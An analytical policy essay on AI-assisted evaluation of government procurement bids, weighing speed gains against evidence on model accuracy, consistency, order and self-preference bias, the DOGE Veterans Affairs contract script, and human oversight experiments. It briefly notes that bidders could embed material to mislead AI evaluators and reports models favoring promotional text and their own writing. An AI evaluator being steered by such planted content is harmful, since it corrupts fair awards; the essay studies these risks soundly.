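The strongest security argument against human decision is that it takes time, and troops go without equipment while they wait. In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested mine-resistant vehicles. The Pentagon did not make them its top purchasing priority until May 2007, and roadside bombs kept killing troops in less protected vehicles. GAO's 2025 review of major weapon programs found that they were expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version.

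Delay can do more harm than a mediocre choice. Suppose a type of drone will be useful for 24 months before the enemy learns to defeat it. A nine-month competition leaves 15 months of use. If AI cuts the competition to three months, the force gets 21 months. Even if the faster process picks a drone that is 10 percent less effective, those 21 months are equivalent to 18.9 months with the better drone.

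This is a strong argument for automating the reading but a much weaker one for removing the SSA, because most of the time saved comes from the work before the decision. If the SSA spends two weeks questioning the evaluators and checking the AI's main findings, the force still gets about 20.5 months of use. With the mine-resistant vehicles, the Pentagon lost much of the time deciding whether to buy them at all, and faster evaluation of bids would not have shortened that delay.

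The argument is stronger for thousands of small, urgent purchases, where even an hour's review of each would create a queue. Officials could set rules and spending limits for these purchases in advance and check a sample afterwards.

The department's recent reforms try to speed up procurement mainly by giving officials more freedom. An April 2025 executive order directed it to prefer commercial products and faster contracting methods, and to consider canceling major programs more than 15 percent over budget or behind schedule. In November 2025 Hegseth announced a wider overhaul that replaces program executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives". Each controls a group of related programs, can move money and effort between them more easily, and answers for the results. The reform therefore relies on named people at least as much as the old system did.

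However, one of the faster methods weakens the legal requirement for human judgment. The 2025 order favors "other transactions", flexible agreements that agencies often use for prototypes. These are generally exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, including its rule that an award must represent the SSA's independent judgment. Officials still have to sign them, but a losing company can't use that rule to argue that the official merely adopted a model's choice.

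The department's guidance on AI does little to fill this gap. In a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, Hegseth required "any lawful use" language in every contract through which the department buys AI services. This requirement covers what suppliers must allow but does not establish what evaluators may do with the tools. The department's 2022 source selection procedures predate ChatGPT. Bidders have to look for terms in individual solicitations, such as Special Operations Command's notice.

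## The speed, cost and accuracy of automated bid evaluation

The argument that human evaluation delays procurement depends on AI being able to shorten a competition by months. Supporters of automation can also argue that software applies the same criteria to every proposal and can't be influenced by job offers from bidders. Human evaluators disagree with each other, misread proposals and occasionally take bribes. An agency that insists on human evaluation may therefore get its equipment later and from a worse supplier.

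For this argument to succeed, AI only has to do better than the people it would replace. The evidence that it does is fairly good for checking documents against fixed requirements, but much weaker for deciding which of several acceptable proposals is best.

### How long awards take

In 2018 GAO found that the Defense Department took an average of 309 days to award complex service contracts, according to *Accelerating the Future* (Novak, Bouffard and Miles, 2025). *Augmented Acquisition* (Haroun, 2026) gives lead times at the Air Force Test Center of 240 days for a competitive source selection and 180 days for a contract negotiated without competition. The paper calls these figures averages in one place and targets in another, so they are only a rough guide.

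If competition adds about 60 days, software that evaluated and compared the bids instantly would save roughly a quarter of the 240 days. It might save somewhat more, because officials also have to evaluate the proposal when there is only one company. But much of the time probably goes into defining the need, writing the solicitation and getting approvals, and an agency can use AI for that work without giving it access to the bids.

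The amount of reading depends on how many companies bid, and large awards may attract only a few. Three companies competed at White Sands. The State of Ohio received 123 proposals for 31 purchases of IT services in 2023 and 2024, or about four per purchase, according to the trade outlet Supply Chain Now.

Chatbots may be changing this. Anil Chaudhry, an adviser at the Department of Transportation, said in October 2026 that the government used to get "maybe 10" responses to a request and now gets 500 (Wilkinson, 2026, *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*). That is one official's impression, and it combines requests for proposals with requests for information, which companies can answer without offering to do any work. The trend is clearer among research funders, where grant applications have risen 57 percent since 2022, according to a finding by the publisher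 Elsevier relayed in *Funding Forward* (Smith, 2026).

Fewer people may be available to read bids. Novak and colleagues report that the defense acquisition workforce had 157,594 members at the end of fiscal 2022, after its civilian part shrank by about 28,000 in a year. Roe and Turnipseed (2026) also say in *Keeping Humans in Command* that the workforce has lost people and experience, but they give no newer count.

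If 500 companies bid for one contract, a single evaluator who spent four hours on each proposal would need about a year to read them all. Without AI, evaluators might only skim them. With four bids, a board can read everything, so AI is worth using only if it improves or shortens the evaluation.

### What pilots have saved

One of the better measured government pilots handled refund claims rather than bids. Portugal offered to reimburse homeowners for energy-saving improvements and received about 80,000 claims, averaging 11 documents each. Reviewers had to check more than 80 items per claim. In the pilot, an AI model extracted details such as the invoice amount and the buyer's name, and software compared them with the claim form. If they matched, the reviewer could skip that item.

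*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers became 20.1 percent more productive with an LLM tool and that the program finished more than two months sooner. Applicants appealed 20.4 percent of decisions, down from 25.8 percent. The team that built the tool produced these figures by comparing results before and after its introduction, without a control group. Reviewers may have sped up because they had more practice, and the later claims may have been easier.

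The same team built a second tool for reviewing applications from companies that wanted government money to expand abroad. This was closer to bid evaluation, because the applications contained more than 50 pages of plans and market analysis. The evidence on speed is much weaker here, as it comes from reviewers' own estimates that the tool could make them up to 30 percent faster. In a test on 764 past applications, the AI had to decide which of a company's planned activities were valid and how to classify them. It agreed with reviewers only about 70 percent of the time and tended to favor the applicants. That would be a problem in bid evaluation, where evaluators have to question what companies write about themselves.

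Haroun runs Eudia, which is developing contracting software with an Air Force squadron in Türkiye. Eudia estimates that its software could cut lead times by 31 percent for small purchases and 43 percent for source selections. It bases this on testing and about five months of operational data, not on a comparison of completed awards. A 43 percent cut would take 103 days off the test center's 240. Competition seems to add only about 60 days, so much of the saving would have to come from preparing documents faster. That is at least consistent with the software's main function, checking documents that officials have written.

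AI clearly speeds up writing. Novak and colleagues cite an MIT experiment in which access to tools like ChatGPT cut the time people spent on writing tasks by 40 percent and raised the quality by 18 percent. An evaluator who has already judged a proposal could probably write up the findings faster too, but the experiment provides little evidence about how AI would affect the judging.

Better evidence about purchasing may come from Chile. J-PAL's *Scaling AI in Public Procurement to Enhance Competition and Performance* describes an evaluation of two AI tools on the country's central purchasing platform. One of the tools helps officials write clearer requests for proposals.

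None of these pilots measured the financial value of faster evaluation, but the saving in wages is easy to estimate. At the $80,000 assumed earlier for five people's work over four weeks, a 20 percent saving is $16,000. If a tool raised the chance of wrongly paying the $29.4 million price difference at White Sands by 1 in 1,800, the expected loss would exceed that saving. For large awards, automation therefore has to be justified by time or accuracy.

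### Picking the best proposal

To compare AI with experienced procurement professionals, researchers had three models (OpenAI's o3, Grok-3-Mini and DeepSeek R1) evaluate the bids for the Ohio purchases, then compared the results with the state's scores. Supply Chain Now reports that the models did extremely well at deciding whether a supplier met the minimum requirements, but were much less reliable at judging which supplier was better.

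When the lowest acceptable price wins, a model that can identify acceptable bids can do most of the evaluation. A best-value tradeoff depends on comparing bids, which the models did less well. However, the Ohio study judged the models against scores from the state's evaluators, and where a model disagreed with them, the evaluators may have been wrong.

Research on grants gives a better idea of how much this matters, because funders often collect several independent scores for each proposal. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), Thelwall, Pride and colleagues had six AI models score 2,267 applications to two British research councils. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two evaluators rank the proposals in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The best model was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which is fairly small.

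| Who is compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two outside reviewers | 0.24 |
| The model and an outside reviewer | 0.19 |
| Two members of the funding panel | 0.38 |
| The model and a panel member | 0.14 |

The model did almost as well as an outside reviewer but much worse than a panel member. Panel members saw the outside reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which may explain some of their agreement. If an official had used the model to pick the better of two proposals, the choice would have matched the reviewers' or panel members' average scores 57 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a random choice.

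When reviewers agree this little, even a perfect evaluator would correlate only moderately with any one of them. Suppose each reviewer's score reflects a proposal's real merit plus some independent error. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, each correlates with real merit, and so with a perfect evaluator's scores, at the square root of 0.24, or about 0.49. By the same reasoning, the model's correlation of 0.19 with a single reviewer implies a correlation with real merit of 0.19/0.49, or about 0.39, while the average of three reviewers would reach about 0.70. Real reviewers share some prejudices, so these figures overstate their accuracy. Still, the figures suggest that the model could replace one reviewer with little loss of accuracy, but not a whole board.

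These numbers almost certainly understate what AI can do now. The research council required models that could run offline, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable than Gemma 3. The study also gave the models only two sections of each application. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes a related test in which models compared proposals for experiments at a neutron research facility two at a time. Thelwall and colleagues report that the correlations with expert scores in that test ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the year and the tool. Because the results vary so widely, an agency can't infer from them how well a model will judge its own bids, and would have to test the model on its own past competitions.

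Giving a model more text doesn't always improve its evaluations. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) tested several models on 1994 applications for Swedish medical fellowships. Scores from one model, Gemma, had a correlation of 0.33 with the expert scores when it read only the titles and summaries, and 0.24 when it read the full proposals. The sample had only 142 proposals, so the difference may be due to chance.

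Agencies with hundreds of bids might prefer to use AI only to remove the weakest. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 959 proposals to an Indian funding program, from which a committee had chosen 323 for expert review. An AI model would have rejected 175 of those 323, compared with 68 for a simple keyword program.

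The comparison put the AI at a disadvantage because the researchers combined the model with rules that excluded any proposal containing certain phrases, and experts had tailored the keyword list to this program. But the test does show that a screening tool can fail badly while its overall results look respectable. The AI system agreed with the committee on 72 percent of all proposals, largely because most were rejects and it was good at rejecting them.

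A Spanish foundation, La Caixa, has a safer design. Its AI picks out the lowest-scoring proposals, and two experts quickly check each one. The foundation rejects a proposal without a full review only if both experts also judge it weak. This saves less time than automatic rejection, but a good proposal is screened out only if all three assessments are wrong.

### Getting the same answer twice

An evaluator should give the same proposal the same score each time. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, tested whether AI does this with six British grant proposals. They also planted flaws in the proposals, such as an inflated budget, an impossible timetable or a missing key person, and checked whether the AI detected them. They tried three review methods, all with the same small OpenAI model.

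| Method | Planted flaws found | Score variation due to real differences between proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole proposal at once | 17% | 14% |
| Five simulated reviewers and a chair | 17% | 11% |
| Read one group of sections at a time | 29% | 50% |

With the first two methods, most of the variation in scores was noise between runs. Reading in sections helped a great deal, but the expensive simulated panel didn't help at all. The model was especially poor at detecting weakened teams, and clearly identified this flaw in only 75 of 889 reviews (8 percent) across the three methods. That would be a serious failing in a competition like White Sands, where staffing was central.

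The study has two important limits: it tested a small model, and it did not give the same flawed proposals to human reviewers, who might also have missed many of the flaws.

The best current models are much more consistent, at least on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple tasks, such as counting objects in a picture or following an instruction exactly. The top five got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. The paper also grouped the tasks into sets of four close variants and measured how often a model would get all four right on four tries each. By that measure, the top five averaged 85.8 percent.

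If mistakes were random, a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get all 16 answers right only about 61 percent of the time. The actual figure is much higher, so the mistakes must cluster on particular questions. An agency that runs a tool twice and compares the answers will therefore catch fewer errors than it might hope. Pictures caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. Proposals contain many organizational charts and schedules, so evaluators should probably check these themselves.

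The test exaggerates how often models fail on ordinary tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that some model had already got wrong. Individual people got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, fewer than the top models did on a single try. If these rates carried over to 200 simple checks on a set of bids, the model would make about 6 mistakes and a person about 18. This is a strong argument for letting AI do such checks, provided that someone rechecks any that could change the winner.

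An AI model's choice can also depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as which option comes first. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), researchers asked AI models to choose between software tools. When the descriptions of two tools were identical, two small models favored the first by a margin of 72 percentage points, while a version of Claude favored the second. The effect was strongest when the descriptions gave the models no reason to prefer either tool.

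Sensitivity to the order of the bids would do the most damage in close competitions, where it could decide the winner. An agency can guard against this by running each comparison in both orders and treating the result as a tie if the preference flips. With four bids, this takes only twelve runs, two for each of the six pairs.

### The Veterans Affairs contract review

In early 2025 a poorly designed AI tool influenced real contracts. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer for the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, wrote a script to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and described it in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025).

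The script gave a general-purpose AI model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or roughly 2,500 words. It had the model label a contract "munchable" if the work was too far removed from patient care or if the department's own employees could easily do it, but gave the model no information about what those employees could do. The model labeled more than 2,000 contracts munchable. It also valued more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

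Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody should simply do what the code recommended, and the department said that its staff reviewed contracts before canceling them. ProPublica found that the department had since canceled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. It is unclear how many of them the staff would have canceled without the list.

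The case involved existing contracts instead of bids, and the script used cheap models that were already outdated. A current model given the whole contract would probably read its value correctly. But without information about an agency's staff, no model can judge whether they could take over a contractor's work. Comparing 50 of the contract values with the department's payment records would have made the error obvious the same day. The case is therefore better evidence of what happens when an agency skips testing than of the limits of AI.

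### How reliable human evaluators are

Human judgment is a weak standard in some of these comparisons. The outside reviewers in the British grant study barely agreed with each other. The Magnox and Defense Intelligence Agency cases show that procurement evaluators also make serious mistakes, but they don't show how often this happens.

People also tend to use rating scales badly. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, summarize a large body of research that finds supervisors' ratings of employees cluster near the middle of the scale and are often too generous. Procurement ratings can similarly fail to distinguish between bidders. At White Sands, both leading bidders were rated "outstanding" overall.

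AI may make this worse. On a scale of 1 to 6, Gemma gave the British grant applications higher average scores than the human reviewers did, and its scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 against the reviewers' 0.8. Thelwall and colleagues consider the scores themselves inaccurate and useful only for ranking. An agency that needs to know whether a proposal is acceptable, and not just whether it is better than another, should be wary of taking such scores at face value.

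Favoritism is harder to detect than disagreement, because evaluators who share a bias may agree perfectly. In *Nepotism and Sexism in Peer-Review* (1997), Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold found that a woman applying in a Swedish fellowship competition had to be about 2.5 times as productive as the average man to receive the same competence score. Applicants with ties to a committee member also scored higher. A model that matched this committee's scores exactly would have reproduced its prejudices. Agreement with experts is therefore a flawed test of an AI evaluator, although in most competitions nothing better is available.

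### Corruption and audit software

Software has no personal interest in which company wins a contract, unlike Darleen Druyun, who wanted a job at Boeing. The value of this advantage depends on how much of the government's waste comes from corruption. *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (2009), by Oriana Bandiera, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti, studied standardized goods bought by Italian public bodies and found that some bodies paid far more than others for the same things. It attributed 83 percent of the estimated waste to inefficiency and the rest to officials who benefited personally.

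The result suggests that AI could save more by helping honest officials notice a bad price than by replacing dishonest ones. But standardized goods are easy to compare, and corruption may well matter more in complex contracts, where officials can hide it behind a judgment about quality.

Brazil uses software to monitor officials' procurement decisions without taking them over. A tool called ALICE scans tender documents soon after agencies publish them and alerts federal auditors to warning signs, such as terms that restrict competition. The auditors then decide whether to investigate. Brazil's comptroller general credits ALICE with helping to stop tenders worth billions of reais.

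That total shows that auditors find some of the alerts useful. It doesn't measure money saved, since an agency that cancels a flawed tender usually still has to buy the goods. It also leaves out the corrupt tenders that ALICE missed and the time auditors spent on false alarms. Yet ALICE can be much less accurate than a tool that picks winners, because a false alarm only takes up some of an auditor's time, while a company can lose a contract if an evaluation finds a weakness that its bid doesn't have.

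ALICE also works early, before bids arrive, so it can catch a rigged specification that even an incorruptible evaluator would faithfully apply.

### When bidders use AI too

Bidders can use the same commercial models as the agencies that evaluate them. Roe and Turnipseed warn of an "AI-to-AI" procurement system, in which the government's software scores proposals written by the bidders' software and people see little of either process.

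AI evaluators may prefer certain writing for reasons unrelated to its substance. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), nine models ranked job applications that different models had written. On average, Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked its own applications 2.1 places above the midpoint and those by a small Llama model 1.5 places below it. If bid evaluation works the same way, a company could gain an advantage by guessing which model the agency uses.

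Adding the applicant's CV substantially reduced bias in five of the nine evaluators but increased it in two. The closest thing to a CV in procurement is a bidder's record of past contracts, so giving the model that record might help reduce bias. The agency would have to test this with its own tool.

Sales language can have a similar effect. In *Advertising to Agents*, models chose from a list of five software tools, one of which had a heavily promotional description. Three models chose that tool every time, wherever it appeared in the list. A version of Claude chose it 47 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. Choosing software from a short description is much simpler than evaluating a 300-page bid, but bidders have a strong incentive to test whether promotional language works there too.

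A dishonest company could go further and put material in its bid to mislead the software. Agencies can forbid this, check for it in advance and disqualify companies that try it, but they may still miss some attempts because new models and new tricks keep appearing. As with tampering, the risk is greatest when evaluators see only the AI's summary.

Honest use of AI also makes proposals harder to judge. A clear, detailed plan used to be some evidence that a company understood the work, because a company that didn't would have struggled to write one. Now almost any bidder can produce a good plan in an afternoon. Federal News Network's *When every proposal is good, what does the government evaluate next?* (2026), a commentary, argues that written proposals are becoming "the minimum expectation, not the competitive advantage". Wilkinson reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement has asked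 companies how it can distinguish real capability from AI-generated text.

This weakens the case for both automated and human evaluation, because reading a bid faster or more carefully won't help if its text no longer shows which company is better.

Jeffrey Koses of the General Services Administration said that AI lowers the cost of writing proposals and so brings in more bidders, according to MeriTalk. More competition may lower prices, and small companies that can't afford professional proposal writers probably gain the most. But Koses also worries that procurement could become a contest over "who can write the best prompt".

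Some research funders have tried to limit the surge in applications. The US National Institutes of Health and China's science ministry bar applications that AI has substantially developed, and European funders require applicants to disclose its use, Smith reports. A ban is hard to enforce and seems poorly suited to procurement, where the government mostly cares whether the company can do the job, not who wrote the proposal.

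A better response is to rely less on descriptions and more on evidence that is hard to fake. An agency can ask for a working demonstration, call previous customers, or question the proposed managers in person, much as the Defense Intelligence Agency did with its recorded presentations. It can also turn claims into promises, for example by requiring a company that claims to have an experienced crew to name the crew in its offer and accept a lower payment if those people don't turn up. These methods take officials' time, which would use up some of the weeks that AI saves on reading.

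## Whether human reviewers catch a machine's errors

Rules that keep a person in an automated decision, such as those in Italy and Canada, are usually based on the assumption that the person will improve it. The earlier estimate of when a review pays for itself was based on reviewers correcting 30 percent of wrong choices and spoiling 0.5 percent of right ones. Both rates can be calculated from two recent experiments with language models. Reviewers caught 20 to 34 percent of the AI's errors, close to the assumed rate, but spoiled at least 10 percent of its correct answers.

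### How a review can fail

Automation bias is the best-known problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too much on automated output while discounting contradictory information. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as an AI's claim that a bid has no safety plan. They make errors of omission when they miss something absent from the tool's output, such as a strength on page 240 of the bid. Omissions are probably harder to prevent, because nothing in the output prompts the evaluator to look for them.

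People can also reject good advice, often after false alarms. An evaluator who has found two mistakes in the tool's work may dismiss its correct warning that a bidder's schedule is impossible.

Rubber-stamping differs from both because the official approves the output without examining it. More time may fix that, but it won't necessarily help an evaluator who has read the AI's argument and found it convincing.

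### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

Green argues that people can't reliably supervise algorithms because they follow bad advice, override good advice, and give extra weight to whatever the algorithm emphasizes. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to check it, which is harder than doing the original task.

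On this view, an oversight rule can be worse than useless, because it reassures the public about a faulty tool and shifts the blame to frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, though the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Something similar could happen in procurement. Special Operations Command has promised that people will make all final judgments, and if that satisfies bidders, nobody may ask how often the command's AI summaries are wrong.

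Some of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little stake in the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal will reoffend. When specialists did tasks similar to their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their risk tool's errors.

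More importantly, Green's criticism applies to a person who checks a machine's decision, whereas in a best-value tradeoff the source selection authority (SSA) is supposed to make the decision. Green would leave decisions that need a lot of discretion mainly or solely to people, and would let an algorithm assist only if tests show that it helps them. This position supports having people weigh the bids, and it undermines the idea that a person's final approval makes a doubtful tool safe.

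Green wants agencies to test a tool together with the staff who will use it, publish the results, get approval from the public or an elected body, and then track how often staff override it. Getting that approval for every procurement tool would be slow, but testing is a modest requirement for software that helps award hundreds of millions of dollars.

### People with AI compared with AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

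Whether people improved on the AI's answers depended on who was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent. Together they managed 69 percent, which was worse than the AI alone. With photographs of birds, people alone scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the machine.

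The best models now make fewer mistakes than individual people on simple checks, so evaluators who redo a current model's page counts and price extractions are probably like the hotel-review readers. Choosing between several good bids may be more like classifying the birds, because the evidence for AI is much weaker on that task.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By October 26 it covered 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the work, though this correlation may have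 other causes.

US law requires a person to make the award, so an agency can't leave the SSA's decision to AI alone. The relevant comparison for that decision is between people with AI and people without it, and AI usually helps. For factual checks that an agency could fully automate, the relevant comparison is between people with AI and AI alone, which is less favorable to people with AI.

### Errors caught and correct answers spoiled

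In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits to each answer 45 multiple-choice questions about eligibility for food benefits. Ninety-four of the caseworkers also saw a chatbot's suggestions. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance, so they knew which were wrong, and varied the chatbot's accuracy from 53 to 100 percent.

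Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49 percent of questions correctly, while those with a chatbot that was at least 96 percent accurate answered 76 percent correctly. The second group would have scored about 20 points higher by copying every chatbot answer. Caseworkers started to fall behind the chatbot when its accuracy reached about 80 percent. Wrong suggestions lowered caseworkers' accuracy most on easy questions, by about two-thirds. Caseworkers' impressions of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy.

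Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 questions each about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent. The published counts imply that the AI alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 percent, so the physicians did worse with its help than it would have done alone. They ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right.

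| | Caseworkers | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| AI's wrong answers that reviewers put right | About 20% | 34% |
| AI's right answers that reviewers spoiled | 27% | 10% |

The caseworkers' rates come from 35 mostly difficult questions. At the physicians' rates, review improves the result only if the tool is wrong more than about 24 percent of the time. If 5 percent of a tool's choices were wrong and each wrong award cost $29.4 million, as in the White Sands example, this review would lose about $2.4 million per award on average.

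These rates are probably too pessimistic for source selection. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, and the caseworkers typically spent less than 40 seconds on a question. An evaluator can check the proposal, and a board that rejects a finding normally has to cite something in the bid.

Specialists who can examine the evidence themselves can do much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI. Across 5,264 readings, AI help corrected a wrong diagnosis in 9.1 percent and reduced accuracy in 0.6 percent. The comparable figures for the skin-disease study are 15 and 3 percent.

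### When there is no right answer

These experiments all concern questions with correct answers, but whether a better plan is worth another $30 million is a judgment call. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied such calls by having 50 professional analysts use an AI agent to analyze data and recommend whether to continue a policy. At each of four steps in the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The agent then made an honest case for that option.

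The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with an expected 50 percent if the agent had no influence. The agent's randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation also had an effect, but it was smaller and may be due to chance. However, the agent's preferences at the four earlier steps alone predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations. An SSA who makes the last choice carefully may similarly be finishing an argument that the tool largely determined when it decided which strengths were "significant".

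Both options were reasonable, so the analysts made no mistakes by following the agent, and a test of accuracy would have shown no errors. The problem is that a coin flip decided choices the analysts would have had to answer for. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

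The experiment was small, and nobody's career or money depended on the result. A source selection authority who expects a protest may well challenge the machine's output more. But agencies should be cautious about accepting an evaluator's sincere statement that the judgment was independent.

### What changes the rates

The best evidence about AI-written reasons comes from MIT Solve, a program that funds social entrepreneurs. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 evaluators screen 48 real proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and some also saw its reasons. Both groups that saw AI recommendations made better decisions than the group that worked alone. The written reasons made people follow the AI more often but didn't improve their decisions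 further. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that in a later version of the study, only the recommendations without reasons improved decisions.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that evaluators followed recommendations on subjective criteria 12 percentage points more often when an explanation was included, but that explanations made no significant difference on objective criteria. This is a concern for source selection, because an agency most needs its own people's judgment on subjective ratings, and a fluent draft has the most influence there.

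In another experiment, Ruth Cohen and colleagues found that people caught 16.2 percent of an AI's errors when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5 percent when it gave only a confidence figure. After the researchers revised the paper in August, the differences between the ways of presenting the AI's advice were no longer statistically significant, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026).

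Explanations can help reviewers. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI when it explained its output. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance when they made the output easy to check. An AI can make its "outstanding" rating of a staffing plan easy to check by citing a page number, but not by adding three smooth paragraphs of justification.

Expertise helps reviewers catch a machine's errors more in some settings than in others. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice about 8 percent of the time in an identification task, compared with 18 percent for the general public. But at MIT Solve, experts and non-experts responded to the AI in much the same way, and years of experience made little difference among the caseworkers.

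Time pressure may affect the size of mistakes more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumor cells made up more than 25 percent of a tissue sample. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7 percent. The rate was the same under time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth.

When an AI offers an answer, people are also reluctant to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions on which the AI's advice was always wrong. Access to the advice cut "I don't know" answers from 44 to 3 percent and correct answers from 27 to 9 percent, according to *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin,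 2026). Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes helped only partly. Because the advice was always wrong, the study doesn't show that AI does harm on balance, but it is a good reason to let evaluators answer "can't tell from the proposal".

Better AI may make people less attentive. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the more reliable a system becomes, the more it costs to motivate people to check it properly. An evaluator who has confirmed 200 correct findings in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be false.

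### Ways to organize the review

Suppose an agency has four 300-page bids for a $500 million contract. Its AI tool lists 240 findings, and staff time costs $100 an hour.

The evaluators could read the bids and record their own views before they see the AI's. If two people read every page at 20 pages an hour, this takes 120 hours, costs $12,000, and gives up most of the reading time that AI could have saved. Green and *Trusting the Tool* both cite evidence that deciding first reduces overreliance, and *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-evaluation system that enforces this order. But it is only a partial remedy, since the physicians in the skin-disease study also answered first and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a medical trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether doctors consulted it before or after forming their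 own opinion. For procurement, the stronger reasons to read first are that evaluators can notice what the tool leaves out and that the agency gets dated evidence of their own judgment.

Another option is to require a page reference for every AI finding. Checking all 240 at ten minutes each takes one person 40 hours and costs $4,000. A reference might have exposed the false weakness at White Sands, because the relevant section of the bid didn't contain the plan that the evaluators criticized. In the skin-disease study, the AI was right 93 percent of the time when a source supported its answer and 66 percent when none did. But citations can also mislead. When the AI wrongly contradicted a physician's correct answer, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported the AI. Evaluators should also search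 the proposal for passages that contradict the finding.

With independent double scoring, two people rate each bid without seeing each other's marks. The second reader accounts for $6,000 of the $12,000 reading cost. Averaging reviewers' scores cancels out some individual errors, but only if the reviewers are independent. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports on MIT research in which people mistook repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. If an evaluator scores a bid from an AI summary and the same AI then gives a similar score, their agreement is very weak evidence that the score is right.

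A second AI check is cheap but has a similar weakness. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and had a model review them. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, a second review scored 28.6 percent in a fresh session and 21.7 percent in the same session. The fresh-session review wasn't clearly better than a single review, which scored 27.1 percent.

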